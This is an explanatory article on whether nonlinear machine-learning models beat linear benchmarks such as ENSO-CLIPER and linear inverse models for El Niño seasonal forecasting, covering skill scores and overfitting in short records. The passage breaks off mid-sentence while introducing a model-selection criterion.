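# Nonlinear machine learning versus linear benchmarks for seasonal forecasting: when does added sophistication pay off?

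## What is a seasonal forecast, and what separates a simple model from a flexible one?

A seasonal forecast predicts the average of a quantity such as rainfall or sea surface temperature over a month or a season, about one month to a year ahead. Some forecasters use dynamical models, which solve the physical equations of the ocean and atmosphere on a supercomputer. Others use statistical models, which apply relations found in past records to present conditions. The traditional statistical model is a linear regression, whose forecast is a weighted sum of a few predictors. Researchers now also try random forests, neural networks and other machine-learning methods that learn the shape of the relation from the data.

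Such methods have done very well where data are plentiful, but seasonal forecasters have little data. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (Beron-Vera, 2026) forecasts the tropical Pacific using a monthly record of sea temperature from December 1949 to July 2026. Those 920 months contain only 20 completed El Niño events.

### Why a season can be predictable when a day is not

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the description of today's weather grow until they swamp the forecast. The *SEAS5 user guide* (2017), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), puts the limit for forecasting daily weather at 10 to 15 days, even with a perfect model. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in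 an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error of a quarter of a degree grows to two degrees in fifteen days.

The limit may be less strict than forecasters long assumed. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and used the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions of its 2020 forecasts. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted to day 33. Nobody can yet find such starting conditions in real time, and 33 days would barely cover the first month of a seasonal forecast.

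Seasonal forecasts rely on the ocean and ice, which change far more slowly than the air above them, so their present state carries information about their state some months from now. The ocean and ice shift the average weather but do not determine the weather on a given day. In Brazil's Nordeste region, for example, rainfall from March to May depends partly on how warm the tropical Pacific and Atlantic are before and during the rains, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. The Met Office says such links are strongest in the tropics.

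This is why forecasters usually give seasonal forecasts as probabilities. They often divide past seasons into three equally common classes, such as dry, near normal and wet, so that each has a one-in-three chance before they consider ocean conditions. A warm Pacific might raise the chance of a wet season to 50%. A dry season could still follow, and one such outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the forecast.

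### El Niño, heat content and the spring barrier

The largest source of seasonal forecast skill is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), an irregular swing of the tropical Pacific between a warm state, El Niño, and a cold state, La Niña. Trade winds normally push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, while cold water wells up in the east. When the winds weaken, warm water spreads back east, which weakens the winds further and strengthens the El Niño. ENSO events usually develop between April and June, peak between October and February, and return every two to seven years, according to the *September 2026 Quick Look* (2026) from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University.

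The standard measure of ENSO is the Niño3.4 index, the average sea surface temperature anomaly in a box from 5°S to 5°N and from 170°W to 120°W. An anomaly is the difference between a value and its long-term average for that time of year. If the box's long-term December average is 26.5°C and it reaches 28.5°C this December, the anomaly is +2.0°C. The threshold for El Niño is a convention that varies by country. The World Meteorological Organization's *Understanding ENSO Indices* (2026) lists 0.5°C for the United States and 0.8°C for Australia.

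The index measures anomalies against a 30-year average, which lags behind the present climate as the ocean warms. The US Climate Prediction Center therefore switched to a relative version in February 2026, as explained in *CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026). The relative index subtracts the average anomaly of the whole tropics and rescales the result. The two versions can differ considerably. In mid-September 2026 the traditional index was +3.0°C for the week, while the Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) put the relative index at +2.1°C for the month. Beron-Vera forecast the traditional index.

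Surface temperature alone leaves out much of what matters for the coming months, mainly heat content, the warmth stored in the upper equatorial Pacific. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), heat content is greatest before and early in an El Niño, and least before and early in a La Niña. During an El Niño the equatorial band gradually loses warm water, which sets up later cooling. *LatENSO v1.0* (Panahi and Bracco, 2026) computes a common measure of heat content, the warm-water volume, from the depth at which the water falls to 20°C, averaged along the equator across the Pacific and expressed as an anomaly in metres. A positive value means the warm layer is thicker than usual, with more heat available for a later El Niño.

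Forecast skill also depends heavily on the time of year. *The Spring Predictability Barrier* (2015), a post on the US government site Climate.gov, compared 20 models over 2002–2011. Models that started from October data explained close to 90% of the variation in Niño3.4 in the following November to January. At the same lead time, from April data to May–July, dynamical models explained less than a third of the variation and statistical models almost none. This sharp fall in skill for forecasts that run through the northern spring is called the spring predictability barrier. Its cause remains in dispute, and with only ten years of data, anything below about 45% could be chance, by the post's estimate. Levine, L'Heureux and Wen found, in a study summarised in Climate.gov's *New research offers insights*, that climate models often give high-confidence El Niño forecasts in spring which then fail.

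### How forecasters measure skill

Lead time is the gap between the date of a forecast and the date it is for, but a "three-month lead" can mean different things in different papers. WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* counts to the start of the target period, so a winter forecast issued at the end of summer has a lead of one season. Beron-Vera counts months from the last observation to the target month.

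Real forecasts accumulate slowly, so most evidence comes from hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made afterwards to test a model. Skill is the accuracy of these forecasts relative to some reference. The two naive references are climatology, which always forecasts the long-term average (an anomaly of zero), and persistence, which assumes that the present anomaly will continue. WMO advises against using plain persistence as a reference for squared error because it is too easy to beat. Damped persistence is a fairer version that multiplies the present anomaly by its past correlation with the later one. If the present anomaly is +2.0°C and the correlation is 0.6, the forecast is +1.2°C.

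Two scores recur throughout the literature. Write f for a forecast anomaly and x for the observed one, and sum over all the cases. The anomaly correlation is

ACC = Σ f·x / √(Σ f² · Σ x²)

and runs from −1 to 1. (A fuller version first subtracts the mean of each series.) Using anomalies matters, as ECMWF (2015) points out, because a forecast could otherwise score well merely for having summer warmer than winter. The mean-squared-error skill score is

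MSSS = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of climatology)

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the long-term average.

In an example with four winters, the forecast temperature anomalies are +1.0, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.0°C, and the observed anomalies are +2.0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.0°C. The products of forecast and observation sum to 3.0, the squared forecasts to 2.5 and the squared observations to 5.5, so ACC = 3.0/√13.75 = 0.81. The forecast errors are −1.0, +1.0, 0 and 0°C, which give a mean squared error of 0.5. Climatology, which forecasts an anomaly of zero every winter, has a mean squared error of 5.5/4 = 1.375, so MSSS = 1 − 0.5/1.375 = 0.64.

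Tripling every forecast leaves the correlation at 0.81, since correlation ignores the size of the swings, but lowers the MSSS to −0.82, which is worse than always forecasting the average. For forecasts without an overall bias, and ignoring a small correction for sample size, MSSS = 2rk − k², where r is the correlation and k is the size of the forecast swings relative to the observed ones. With full-sized swings (k = 1), the score is positive only if r exceeds 0.5, a common threshold for a useful ENSO forecast. Less certain forecasts should therefore have smaller swings, and damping them to k = r gives a score of r², which is never negative.

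The choice of reference can change the story completely. Beron-Vera fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) to a handful of past Niño3.4 values and compared its typical error with both naive forecasts:

| Lead | Error relative to persistence | Error relative to climatology | MSSS against climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
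| 3 months | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 6 months | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The model seems to improve at longer lead times when compared with persistence, but its advantage over climatology shrinks steadily and almost disappears at 9 to 12 months.

### A linear model with engineered predictors

Suppose a forecaster wants Niño3.4 three months ahead. The present index N is an obvious predictor, and heat content H is another. The spring barrier suggests a third: the present anomaly should count for more in October than in April. A seasonal factor c that equals +1 in October, −1 in April and 0 in January and July can express this, as c = cos(2π(m − 10)/12) does, with m the number of the month. The regression is then

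forecast = b₀ + b₁N + b₂H + b₃(c × N)

Choosing and transforming predictors in this way, from knowledge of the system and before any fitting, is feature engineering. With made-up but plausible coefficients b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.7, b₂ = 0.02 per metre and b₃ = 0.3, the model gives:

| Start | N (°C) | H (m) | c × N | Forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | +1.0 | +10 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| April | +1.0 | +10 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
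| April | −0.5 | +15 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The same warm ocean leads to a strong forecast in October and a weak one in April because the forecast depends on the product of two inputs, c × N. This makes the forecast nonlinear in the inputs, but the model is still called linear because doubling all the coefficients doubles the forecast. During fitting, c × N is just another column of numbers, so least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, only needs to solve four linear equations in four unknowns. The model also stays linear if we add a squared term, b₄N². This term adds one more coefficient and lets the response curve, so that strong warm events can behave differently from strong cold ones. In b₁·exp(b₂N), by contrast, b₂ is inside the exponential, and a computer has to search for its best value step by step.

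Real benchmarks look much like this. Panahi and Bracco use a regression with four predictors: Niño3.4, warm-water volume, and the change in each over the past three months. They also tried two versions whose coefficients vary with the season, but neither met the acceptance test they had set, so even physically sensible refinements need to be tested. Linear inverse models, which forecast many variables at once, belong to the same broad family.

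### Models that learn the shape

In a regression, the forecaster chooses which curves and products of predictors to allow, and only their coefficients are estimated from the data. A flexible model also learns more of the relationship's form from the data.

A regression tree splits the past cases by a threshold, such as "heat content above 8 m", then splits each group again, and forecasts the average outcome of the group the new case falls into. Its forecast therefore changes in steps as the inputs change. A random forest smooths these steps by averaging hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random resampling of the data. Since every forecast is an average of past outcomes, a standard forest can never predict an El Niño stronger than the strongest in its training data.

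Kernel methods compare the new case with every past case and add up a contribution from each, with the most similar cases counting most. A width setting determines what counts as similar. A narrow width lets the fitted curve follow every wiggle in the data, while a wide one makes the curve nearly flat or straight. The model has one coefficient for each past case, so it grows with the record, which is why statisticians call such methods nonparametric.

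A neural network is built from units, each of which passes a weighted sum of the predictors through a simple nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results. Training adjusts all the weights together, and with enough units the network can approximate almost any smooth relationship. The number of weights grows quickly. A network with three predictors and a single layer of ten units has 51 weights, compared with four in the regression above. The learned correction that Panahi and Bracco add to their regression has 79,682 weights, and their whole record is 522 months long.

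A flexible model can also use engineered predictors. Beron-Vera distinguishes the representation (which facts about the present go in) from the map (how the model turns them into a forecast). A neural network given heat content may well beat a regression given only surface temperature, but the improvement could come entirely from heat content. Testing whether flexibility helps requires giving both models the same information.

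### Turning points and the price of flexibility

Flexible models might seem most promising at turning points, when a series starts, peaks or reverses. Examples include the onset of El Niño and the start of a recession. Turning points are often clear only later. Beron-Vera counts an El Niño when the index stays at or above 0.5°C for at least five months in a row, so nobody can confirm the first month until the fifth has passed. Peaks are also hard to identify as they happen. In late October 2026 the central Pacific cooled and a few scientists thought that year's very strong El Niño had peaked, but a month later it looked likely to strengthen a little more, Simon Mason wrote in SEI's *What (not) to expect when you're expecting El Niño*.

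A persistence forecast misses every turning point because it assumes current conditions will continue. A linear regression can predict one. In the last row of the table above, for example, a cool ocean with plenty of stored heat gives a forecast on the warm side of zero. Predicting turning points therefore doesn't by itself require a nonlinear model. One is needed only for relations that the regression cannot express, such as a threshold beyond which warming reinforces itself.

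Even when the true relation is curved, a flexible model may not forecast better. Part of the forecast error comes from unpredictable weather and is the same for any model. A flexible model can remove the error that comes from forcing a curve into the wrong shape, but it also adds error because it must estimate more from the same few dozen cases and will fit some of their chance features, which is called overfitting. The extra flexibility helps only if it removes more error than it adds. Suppose missing a real curve adds 0.05 squared degrees to the regression's error. If learning that curve from the record adds 0.02 of estimation error, the flexible model forecasts better. If learning it adds 0.08, the regression is still more accurate, even though its shape is wrong. A forecaster who already suspects the curve can often add it to the regression as a single squared term, which leaves the flexible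 model much less to improve.

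## How do the linear benchmarks work, and how good are they?

The simplest serious benchmark for ENSO uses only the recent history of the Niño3.4 index. *Complicated ENSO models do not significantly outperform very simple ENSO models* (Halide, 2008) uses a model called IndOzy to forecast the index up to 12 months ahead from five of its past values. *Seasonal ENSO forecasting* (Halide, 2017) describes IndOzy as a linear multiple regression.

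Past values help because they show which way the index is moving. Suppose a regression gives a weight of 1.2 to the present anomaly and −0.4 to the anomaly three months ago. If the index has risen from +0.5°C to +1.0°C over those three months, the forecast is +1.0°C, but if it has fallen from +1.5°C to +1.0°C, the forecast is only +0.6°C. Older values also carry some indirect information about variables the model does not include, such as heat content.

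On data from 1856 to 2005, IndOzy gave useful forecasts up to four months ahead, only slightly behind the best dynamical model in Halide's comparison. It did less well against newer models over 2003–2016, when Halide found it useful up to three seasonal leads, compared with four for the statistical models in IRI's archive and six for the dynamical ones.

More flexible functions of the same past values may not close that gap. Beron-Vera let a model use powers and products of past Niño3.4 values and found no systematic improvement. When each model forecast three months ahead by using its own forecasts as inputs, the linear version had a typical error of 0.51°C, compared with about 0.62°C for deep recurrent networks, a type of neural network designed for sequences. A weighted sum seems to extract nearly all the useful information in the index's own history, so a better forecast needs other predictors.

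### ENSO-CLIPER

The best-known regression benchmark is ENSO-CLIPER, which Knaff and Landsea (1997) introduced in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*. Hurricane forecasters had long used models of this kind as a standard to beat, and Knaff and Landsea built one for ENSO because they thought plain persistence was too weak. In January 1988, for example, the eastern Pacific was 0.75°C warmer than average, down from 2.03°C the previous September. Persistence predicted continued warmth, but a strong La Niña followed within months. Any model that forecast a return to normal would have beaten persistence, even one that only extrapolated the recent cooling.

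ENSO-CLIPER has 14 candidate predictors: recent averages and changes of four Pacific temperature indices and of the Southern Oscillation Index, which compares air pressure at Tahiti and Darwin. Because persistence depends strongly on the time of year, Knaff and Landsea fitted a separate regression for each starting month, lead time and target index, 480 in all. They kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant and explained at least another 2.5% of the variance. Each equation has between zero and four predictors, and an equation with none forecasts the long-term average.

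These are two of the equations for Niño3.4 forecasts made on 1 January:

January–March = 0.065 + 0.693 × (Niño3.4 in December)

October–December = 0.037 − 0.899 × (Niño3.4 in the past October–December) + 2.432 × (change in Niño4 from July–September to October–December)

Niño4 is the temperature anomaly in a box further west. If Niño3.4 has been at +1.5°C and Niño4 has not changed, the model forecasts +1.1°C for the coming January–March and −1.3°C for the following October–December. The forecast changes sign because a warm winter was often followed by a cold one in the data used to fit the regression.

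A regression fitted to 43 years will look better on those years than on new ones. Knaff and Landsea estimated the artificial part of the explained variance as

A = (M/N)(1 − R²) / (1 − M/N)

where M is the number of predictors kept, N the number of years and R² the share of variance explained in the hindcast. They then subtracted twice this amount. With two predictors and an R² of 0.40, A is 0.03 and the expected R² on new data is 0.34. The correction counts the predictors kept but ignores the search through 14 candidates, so it is probably too small. Performance after 1992, on data outside the fit, did fall somewhat more than expected, though that was a short and unusual period.

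Even after the correction, ENSO-CLIPER was far better than persistence beyond the first season. The table gives the share of Niño3.4 variance explained, averaged over all starting months:

| Months ahead | ENSO-CLIPER | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 81% | 74% |
| 3–5 | 55% | 34% |
| 6–8 | 34% | 7% |
| 9–11 | 24% | 0% |

### The 1997–98 El Niño

The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 was the first major event that many groups forecast in real time, and the press widely reported it as a triumph for dynamical models. Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?*, scored 12 statistical and dynamical models against ENSO-CLIPER over seven seasons, from just before the event to just after it. None of the 12 had a smaller error than ENSO-CLIPER at any lead up to eight months. The table shows typical errors (root-mean-square, in °C) for some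 of the Niño3.4 forecasts:

| Model | 0–2 months | 3–5 months | 6–8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.06 |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| US national centre's dynamical model | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| Canonical correlation analysis (linear) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.67 |

The neural network's squared error at 6–8 months was about a third lower than that of persistence, but more than twice that of ENSO-CLIPER. (Two of the network's forecasts were for a neighbouring region, which barely changes the comparison.)

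ENSO-CLIPER was not especially good either. At leads of 6–8 months, every model, including ENSO-CLIPER, forecast no more than about half of the peak warming. At those leads, the US dynamical model's error for the onset was 31% lower than ENSO-CLIPER's, and a linear inverse model's error for the decay was 22% lower, but no model forecast both the onset and the decay well. Beyond eight months, canonical correlation analysis and a method based on similar past cases had errors more than 5% lower than ENSO-CLIPER's.

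Landsea and Knaff acknowledge that seven forecasts of one event are too few to rank a dozen models reliably. They also concede that ENSO-CLIPER could be seen as more than a "no-skill" forecast because it captures how ENSO usually develops. They are still right that a complicated model has not yet justified its complexity if it cannot beat a small regression. Halide also found later that no model differed significantly from ENSO-CLIPER at seasonal leads of three to six.

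### The linear inverse model

ENSO-CLIPER uses a separate equation for each lead time and works with a few regional averages. A linear inverse model (LIM) forecasts whole maps, using one set of coefficients for all lead times.

A map of the Pacific has thousands of grid points, far too many for a regression fitted to a few hundred months. But neighbouring points tend to warm and cool together, so a small number of fixed patterns can describe most of the variation. Each month's map is then roughly a weighted sum of these patterns, and the weights are its principal components. In *ENSO Forecast Seasonality Using the UW-PSL Cyclostationary Linear Inverse Model*, Vimont, Wang and colleagues use a baseline LIM with 11 components for sea surface temperature and five for sea level, which reflects heat content. They capture 82% of the variance in temperature and 63% of the variance in sea level.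 The LIM therefore represents the state of the tropical Pacific each month as a list of 16 numbers, z.

The model assumes that this state changes according to

dz/dt = Lz + noise

where L is a fixed 16 × 16 matrix. Its entries describe how each component affects its own rate of change and that of the others. The noise stands for weather, such as bursts of westerly wind, that pushes the ocean around but is unpredictable months ahead.

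To estimate L, start from the solution of the equation over a time τ:

z(t + τ) = exp(Lτ) z(t) + the effect of noise arriving after t

Here exp is the matrix exponential. Now multiply both sides by the transpose of z(t) and average over the whole record. Later noise is uncorrelated with the present state, so its term averages to zero. This leaves

C(τ) = exp(Lτ) C(0)

where C(0) is the covariance matrix of the components in the same month and C(τ) is the covariance matrix between the components at one time and those a time τ later. Both come straight from the data. The matrix that carries the state forward is therefore

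G(τ) = exp(Lτ) = C(τ) C(0)⁻¹

and L is the matrix logarithm of G(τ), divided by τ. This is the same answer as an ordinary least-squares regression of the later state on the earlier one. Forecasters estimate it once, at a short lag such as one or three months, and the forecast for any other lead is exp(L × lead)z.

With one variable, the method reduces to damped persistence. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.9, then G for one month is 0.9 and the six-month forecast is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 times the present anomaly. The same equations give the expected error, C(0) − G(τ)C(0)G(τ)ᵀ. For one variable with variance 1, the error variance at six months is 1 − 0.53² = 0.72.

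The method also provides a test of its assumption. If the system is linear with rapidly varying noise, L should be the same whichever lag is used to estimate it. *The Multiple Scales of El Niño*, lecture notes by Penland, one of the method's developers, reports that ENSO passes this test, while the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, fails it. She describes El Niño as "so complicated that it's basically linear and stochastic" on timescales longer than a season. The underlying physics is still nonlinear, but the claim is that its fast nonlinear parts average out over a month into a linear effect plus noise.

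### How a linear model can make an anomaly grow

A stable linear model with a single variable can only shrink an anomaly, but when there are several variables, an anomaly in one can grow for months because another adds to it, even while the system as a whole loses energy.

Take a surface temperature anomaly T, in °C, and a heat content anomaly H, in arbitrary units. Suppose that each month

new T = 0.8T + 0.4H

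new H = 0.9H − 0.1T

Stored heat warms the surface, and a warm surface drains the stored heat. Starting from a slightly warm surface and plenty of stored heat, with no noise, the model gives:

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| H | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

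The surface anomaly grows almost fivefold in four months, peaks, and eventually turns slightly cold. But the underlying oscillation weakens by about 13% a month, and without new noise all anomalies would die away.

Growth can also come from two patterns that partly cancel at first. Suppose a slowly fading pattern adds 1.0°C to Niño3.4 and a quickly fading one subtracts 0.8°C, leaving +0.2°C. If they keep 95% and 70% of their strength each month, after six months they contribute +0.74°C and −0.09°C. The index has risen to about +0.64°C even though both patterns have shrunk.

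Penland and Sardeshmukh (1995), in *The optimal growth of tropical sea surface temperature anomalies*, explained observed ENSO growth by the interaction of at least three damped patterns with periods longer than two years and decay times of four to eight months. Random weather occasionally produces a starting state from which these patterns reinforce one another. A LIM can calculate the starting state that grows most over a given lead. According to Penland's notes, this state occurs six to eight months before a mature El Niño.

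The LIM did well in early tests. *Prediction of Niño 3 sea-surface temperature anomalies using linear inverse modeling* (Penland and Magorian, 1993) reported an error of about half a degree at nine months for Niño3, a region that overlaps Niño3.4 to the east. The model used only sea-surface temperature, and adding the Indian Ocean or the rest of the tropics made little difference. However, an average error over ordinary years can be a poor guide to a very large event. During the 1997–98 event, the LIM's Niño3 error at 9–11 months was 2.17°C in Landsea and Knaff's comparison, against 1.93°C for ENSO-CLIPER.

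### A separate operator for each month

The standard LIM is stationary, meaning L is the same all year. In reality, El Niño and La Niña events tend to grow in late summer and early autumn and decay in winter (northern hemisphere seasons). A cyclostationary LIM, or CSLIM, captures this by estimating a separate matrix for each calendar month. A forecast from April to July multiplies the April state by the April-to-May matrix, then the May-to-June matrix, then the June-to-July matrix.

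Using a separate matrix for each calendar month leaves only one-twelfth of the data for estimating each one. Vimont and colleagues used records from 1958 to 2022, so they had 65 cases per calendar month from which to estimate 256 coefficients. To steady the estimates, they averaged the covariances over three neighbouring months before calculating each matrix. The noise, like the matrix, varies with the season.

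The CSLIM was tested by removing five years at a time, along with a two-year buffer on each side, and forecasting the removed years from a model fitted to the rest. For the first four months it was about as accurate as the stationary LIM. Most of its advantage in correlation came at leads of 6 to 12 months, especially for winter targets. Its 11-month forecast of January, made from February, was about as good as the stationary LIM's nine-month forecast made from April. Overall, the CSLIM could forecast one to two months further ahead with similar accuracy. For forecasts from spring to early summer it was no better, and occasionally slightly worse.

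The pattern of gains makes physical sense. In the CSLIM, the main ENSO pattern grows between August and October, no matter how early the forecast began. The stationary LIM cannot represent seasonal growth directly, so it approximates it with an additional two-year cycle that at first offsets part of the warming and then fades. Because this cycle fades over about four months, the approximation works only for short forecasts.

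In April 2023, for example, the stationary LIM and the CSLIM both predicted an El Niño, but the stationary LIM had it peaking in September and the CSLIM in November, which was closer to the actual peak. Niño3.4 was 2.18°C above its 1958–2022 average that December. The CSLIM had given a 36% chance of exceeding that value, and the stationary LIM had given 12%.

Vimont and colleagues also fitted the CSLIM only to data from before 2002 and compared it with 22 models in IRI's archive, using forecasts that started between 2002 and 2024. It could forecast one to two months further ahead than the average archived statistical model with the same accuracy, and it was about as accurate as the average dynamical model. For forecasts of the following winter that started between July and September, it had a lower error than all 22 models. It also clearly beat the statistical models on forecasts that started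 between January and April, which extend across the spring barrier.

This comparison favours the CSLIM somewhat. The groups in the archive issued their forecasts in real time, while Vimont and colleagues ran theirs afterwards, with the benefit of later research on how to design such a model. Many of the archived statistical models, especially the older ones, also did not include heat content or seasonality. Beating their average does not show that the CSLIM beats the best modern statistical model.

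Letting the model vary with the seasons improves probability forecasts too. The stationary LIM predicts too little variation late in the year, when ENSO is strongest. At a six-month lead, it therefore forecast neutral conditions for that season almost twice as often as they occurred, compared with about 1.4 times for the CSLIM. These figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because the models were tested on the same years they were fitted to.

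The CSLIM still underpredicts the size of El Niño but predicts the size of La Niña well. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the cases, though missing nonlinearity could also contribute. Choosing years in which a large El Niño developed favours years in which unpredictable winds happened to add warmth after the forecast began. When the researchers instead chose years by their starting conditions in June, the difference shrank considerably. They concluded that nonlinearity, or noise that depends on the state of the ocean, probably plays a small part.

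### Where the improvements came from

Seasonality is one of several improvements that keep the model linear. Australian researchers significantly improved a LIM's ENSO forecasts by including the upper South Pacific Ocean, according to CLEX's *A simple model could forecast ENSO and PDO* (2020). Lien, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *CS-Colored-LIM*, let the noise persist from one moment to the next, as real weather disturbances do. Seasonality helped their forecasts up to 12 months ahead, and the persistent noise helped beyond that. Another seasonal version, the Wyrtki-CSLIM, has shown skill up to 15 months ahead, according to US CLIVAR, a climate research programme.

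A LIM can also correct another model's errors. In *Error correction of model analog forecasts using a linear inverse model*, Kim and Shin (2026) started with forecasts made by finding states in climate simulations that resemble the present and following how they evolve. A LIM could predict part of the error in these forecasts, and correcting for it improved hindcasts for 1961–2023 at every lead from 1 to 12 months.

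Panahi and Bracco refitted the rival models on the same years, so their results can be used to compare the effect of changing predictors with the effect of changing models. They scored the forecasts by anomaly correlation over leads of 1 to 18 months. XRO, the extended nonlinear recharge oscillator, is a small ENSO model whose terms, some of them nonlinear, were chosen on physical grounds. The echo-state network is a neural network with mostly random, fixed internal weights.

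| Model | Predictors | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Four-predictor regression | Tropical Pacific | 0.565 |
| Same regression plus learned correction | Tropical Pacific | 0.619 |
| XRO | Tropical Pacific | 0.654 |
| XRO | Tropical Pacific and remote regions | 0.685 |
| Deep echo-state network | Tropical Pacific and remote regions | 0.667 |

The learned correction raises the regression's score by 0.054. The corrected forecast scores 0.035 lower than XRO with tropical Pacific predictors, but this difference is too small to be statistically clear. Adding information from other regions raises XRO's score by 0.031 without changing the type of model, and the more flexible echo-state network does no better with the same regions.

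A linear model can gain a month or two of lead over a stationary LIM from seasonality alone, so a claim that a neural network adds that much needs careful reading. The stronger benchmark, the CSLIM, is also easy to use, since Vimont and colleagues have published its code and it can produce thousands of forecasts in a few seconds.

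## Why do flexible models overfit short records?

A flexible model improves a forecast only if it removes more error than it adds. With a short record it can add a lot of error, because it can fit random variation in that record as easily as a real pattern.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the outcome y depends on present conditions x through some true relation f, so that y = f(x) + noise. The noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ², and stands for weather that nobody can predict months ahead. A forecaster fits a model to the past record and gets a forecast g(x). Another record of the same length, from the same climate, would contain different weather and lead to a somewhat different g. Averaged over all such records (written E), the squared error is

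E[(y − g)²] = σ² + (E[g] − f)² + E[(g − E[g])²]

We can derive this by splitting the error y − g into the noise, f − E[g] and E[g] − g, then squaring the sum. The cross-products average to zero because future noise is independent of the past record and E[g] − g averages to zero.

No model can reduce σ². The middle term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average forecast lies from the truth. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the forecast would change from one record to another.

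Take a starting state from which the true expected anomaly is +1.0°C, and imagine five forecasters who each have a different 40-year record. With made-up forecasts, the errors might look like this:

| Model | Five forecasts (°C) | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.094 |
| Flexible model | 1.5, 0.6, 1.2, 0.5, 1.2 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

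The flexible model's five forecasts average to exactly the right value, but a real forecaster has only one record and so gets just one of them. The regression always forecasts too low, yet its expected error is smaller.

Flexible models have high variance because each forecast is based on fewer past cases. If three predictors are each divided into low, middle and high values, there are 27 combinations, so 40 years of data provide about 1.5 years per combination. A forecast that copies the most similar year also copies that year's noise, so its expected squared error is 2σ² even if the match is perfect, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Averaging the ten most similar years lowers this to 1.1σ², but ten years are a quarter of the record, and many of them will not be very similar, which adds bias. A linear regression assumes the same slope everywhere, so all 40 years help to estimate the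 same few coefficients.

### How many independent cases are there?

Seventy-five years of monthly data contain 900 values but less information than 900 independent cases would, because the tropical Pacific changes slowly and each month's temperature is largely a repeat of the last. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated record.

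For the correlation between two series, it can be worked out as follows. Suppose the series are unrelated, and that each has a correlation of r with itself one month later, r² two months later, and so on. Their sample correlation will still differ from zero by chance, with a variance of about

(1/n)(1 + 2r² + 2r⁴ + …) = (1/n)(1 + r²)/(1 − r²)

With n independent cases, the variance would be 1/n. The effective sample size is therefore

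n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

For r = 0.9, 900 months are equivalent to 900 × 0.19/1.81, or about 94, independent months. If all 900 were independent, chance correlations would stay within about ±0.07 in 95% of cases, but with 94 the range widens to ±0.21. A forecaster could therefore easily mistake a chance correlation of 0.15 for solid evidence that a predictor works.

The formula is only approximate for ENSO, because ENSO anomalies tend to reverse sign rather than simply fade. The effective size also depends on what the forecaster is estimating. For a long-term average, the formula is n(1 − r)/(1 + r), which gives the same 900 months an effective size of only 47.

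For learning how El Niño events develop, the number of events in a record matters more than the number of months. Beron-Vera's 920-month record has only 20 completed events, and very strong events are rarer still. A flexible model could help most in extreme conditions, where a curve departs furthest from a straight line, but it has the fewest cases to learn from there.

### What each extra coefficient costs

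For a regression fitted by ordinary least squares, there is a simple formula for the cost of estimating coefficients. With p predictors and n past cases, the expected squared error on new data is about

σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

Here σ² is the residual variance, the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the best coefficients. The formula is exact when the cases are independent, the predictors are jointly normal, the noise has constant variance, and the new cases come from the same climate as the old ones. It also requires that the true averages are known, so that the regression needs no constant term, and that the forecaster chose the predictors before looking at the data.

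Suppose a forecaster has 40 seasons of data and three predictors, and considers adding their three squares and three pairwise products, for a total of nine predictors. The factor would rise from 1 + 3/36 = 1.08 to 1 + 9/30 = 1.30, so the new terms must cut the residual variance by about 17% to break even (1.08/1.30 = 0.83). With 400 seasons, a cut of about 1.5% would be enough.

| Predictors | 40 cases | 94 cases | 400 cases |
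|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 4.33 | 1.48 | 1.08 |

Squares and products probably increase the error somewhat more than estimated, because they are not normally distributed and a few extreme years dominate them. As p approaches n, the error grows without limit. When p exceeds n, least squares has no unique solution, although some finance researchers argue that very large models can predict better again if suitably constrained.

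A model's fit to the past does not show this problem. With least squares, the average squared error on the training data is about σ²(1 − p/n), which always falls as p rises. If the six extra terms in the example were useless, the training error would still fall by 16%, while the error on new data would rise by 20%.

DelSole (2010), in *Artificial Skill and Overfitting*, gives an example with ten points scattered around a straight line. The standard error was 3.76 for a fitted line and 3.01 for a fifth-degree polynomial. Adding a predictor made of random numbers lowered it further, to 2.98, and a ninth-degree polynomial passed through every point. On new points from the same source, only the straight line fit well.

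Some selection rules try to correct for this by adding a penalty for complexity to the training error. The corrected Akaike criterion, in the form DelSole uses, picks the model with the lowest value of

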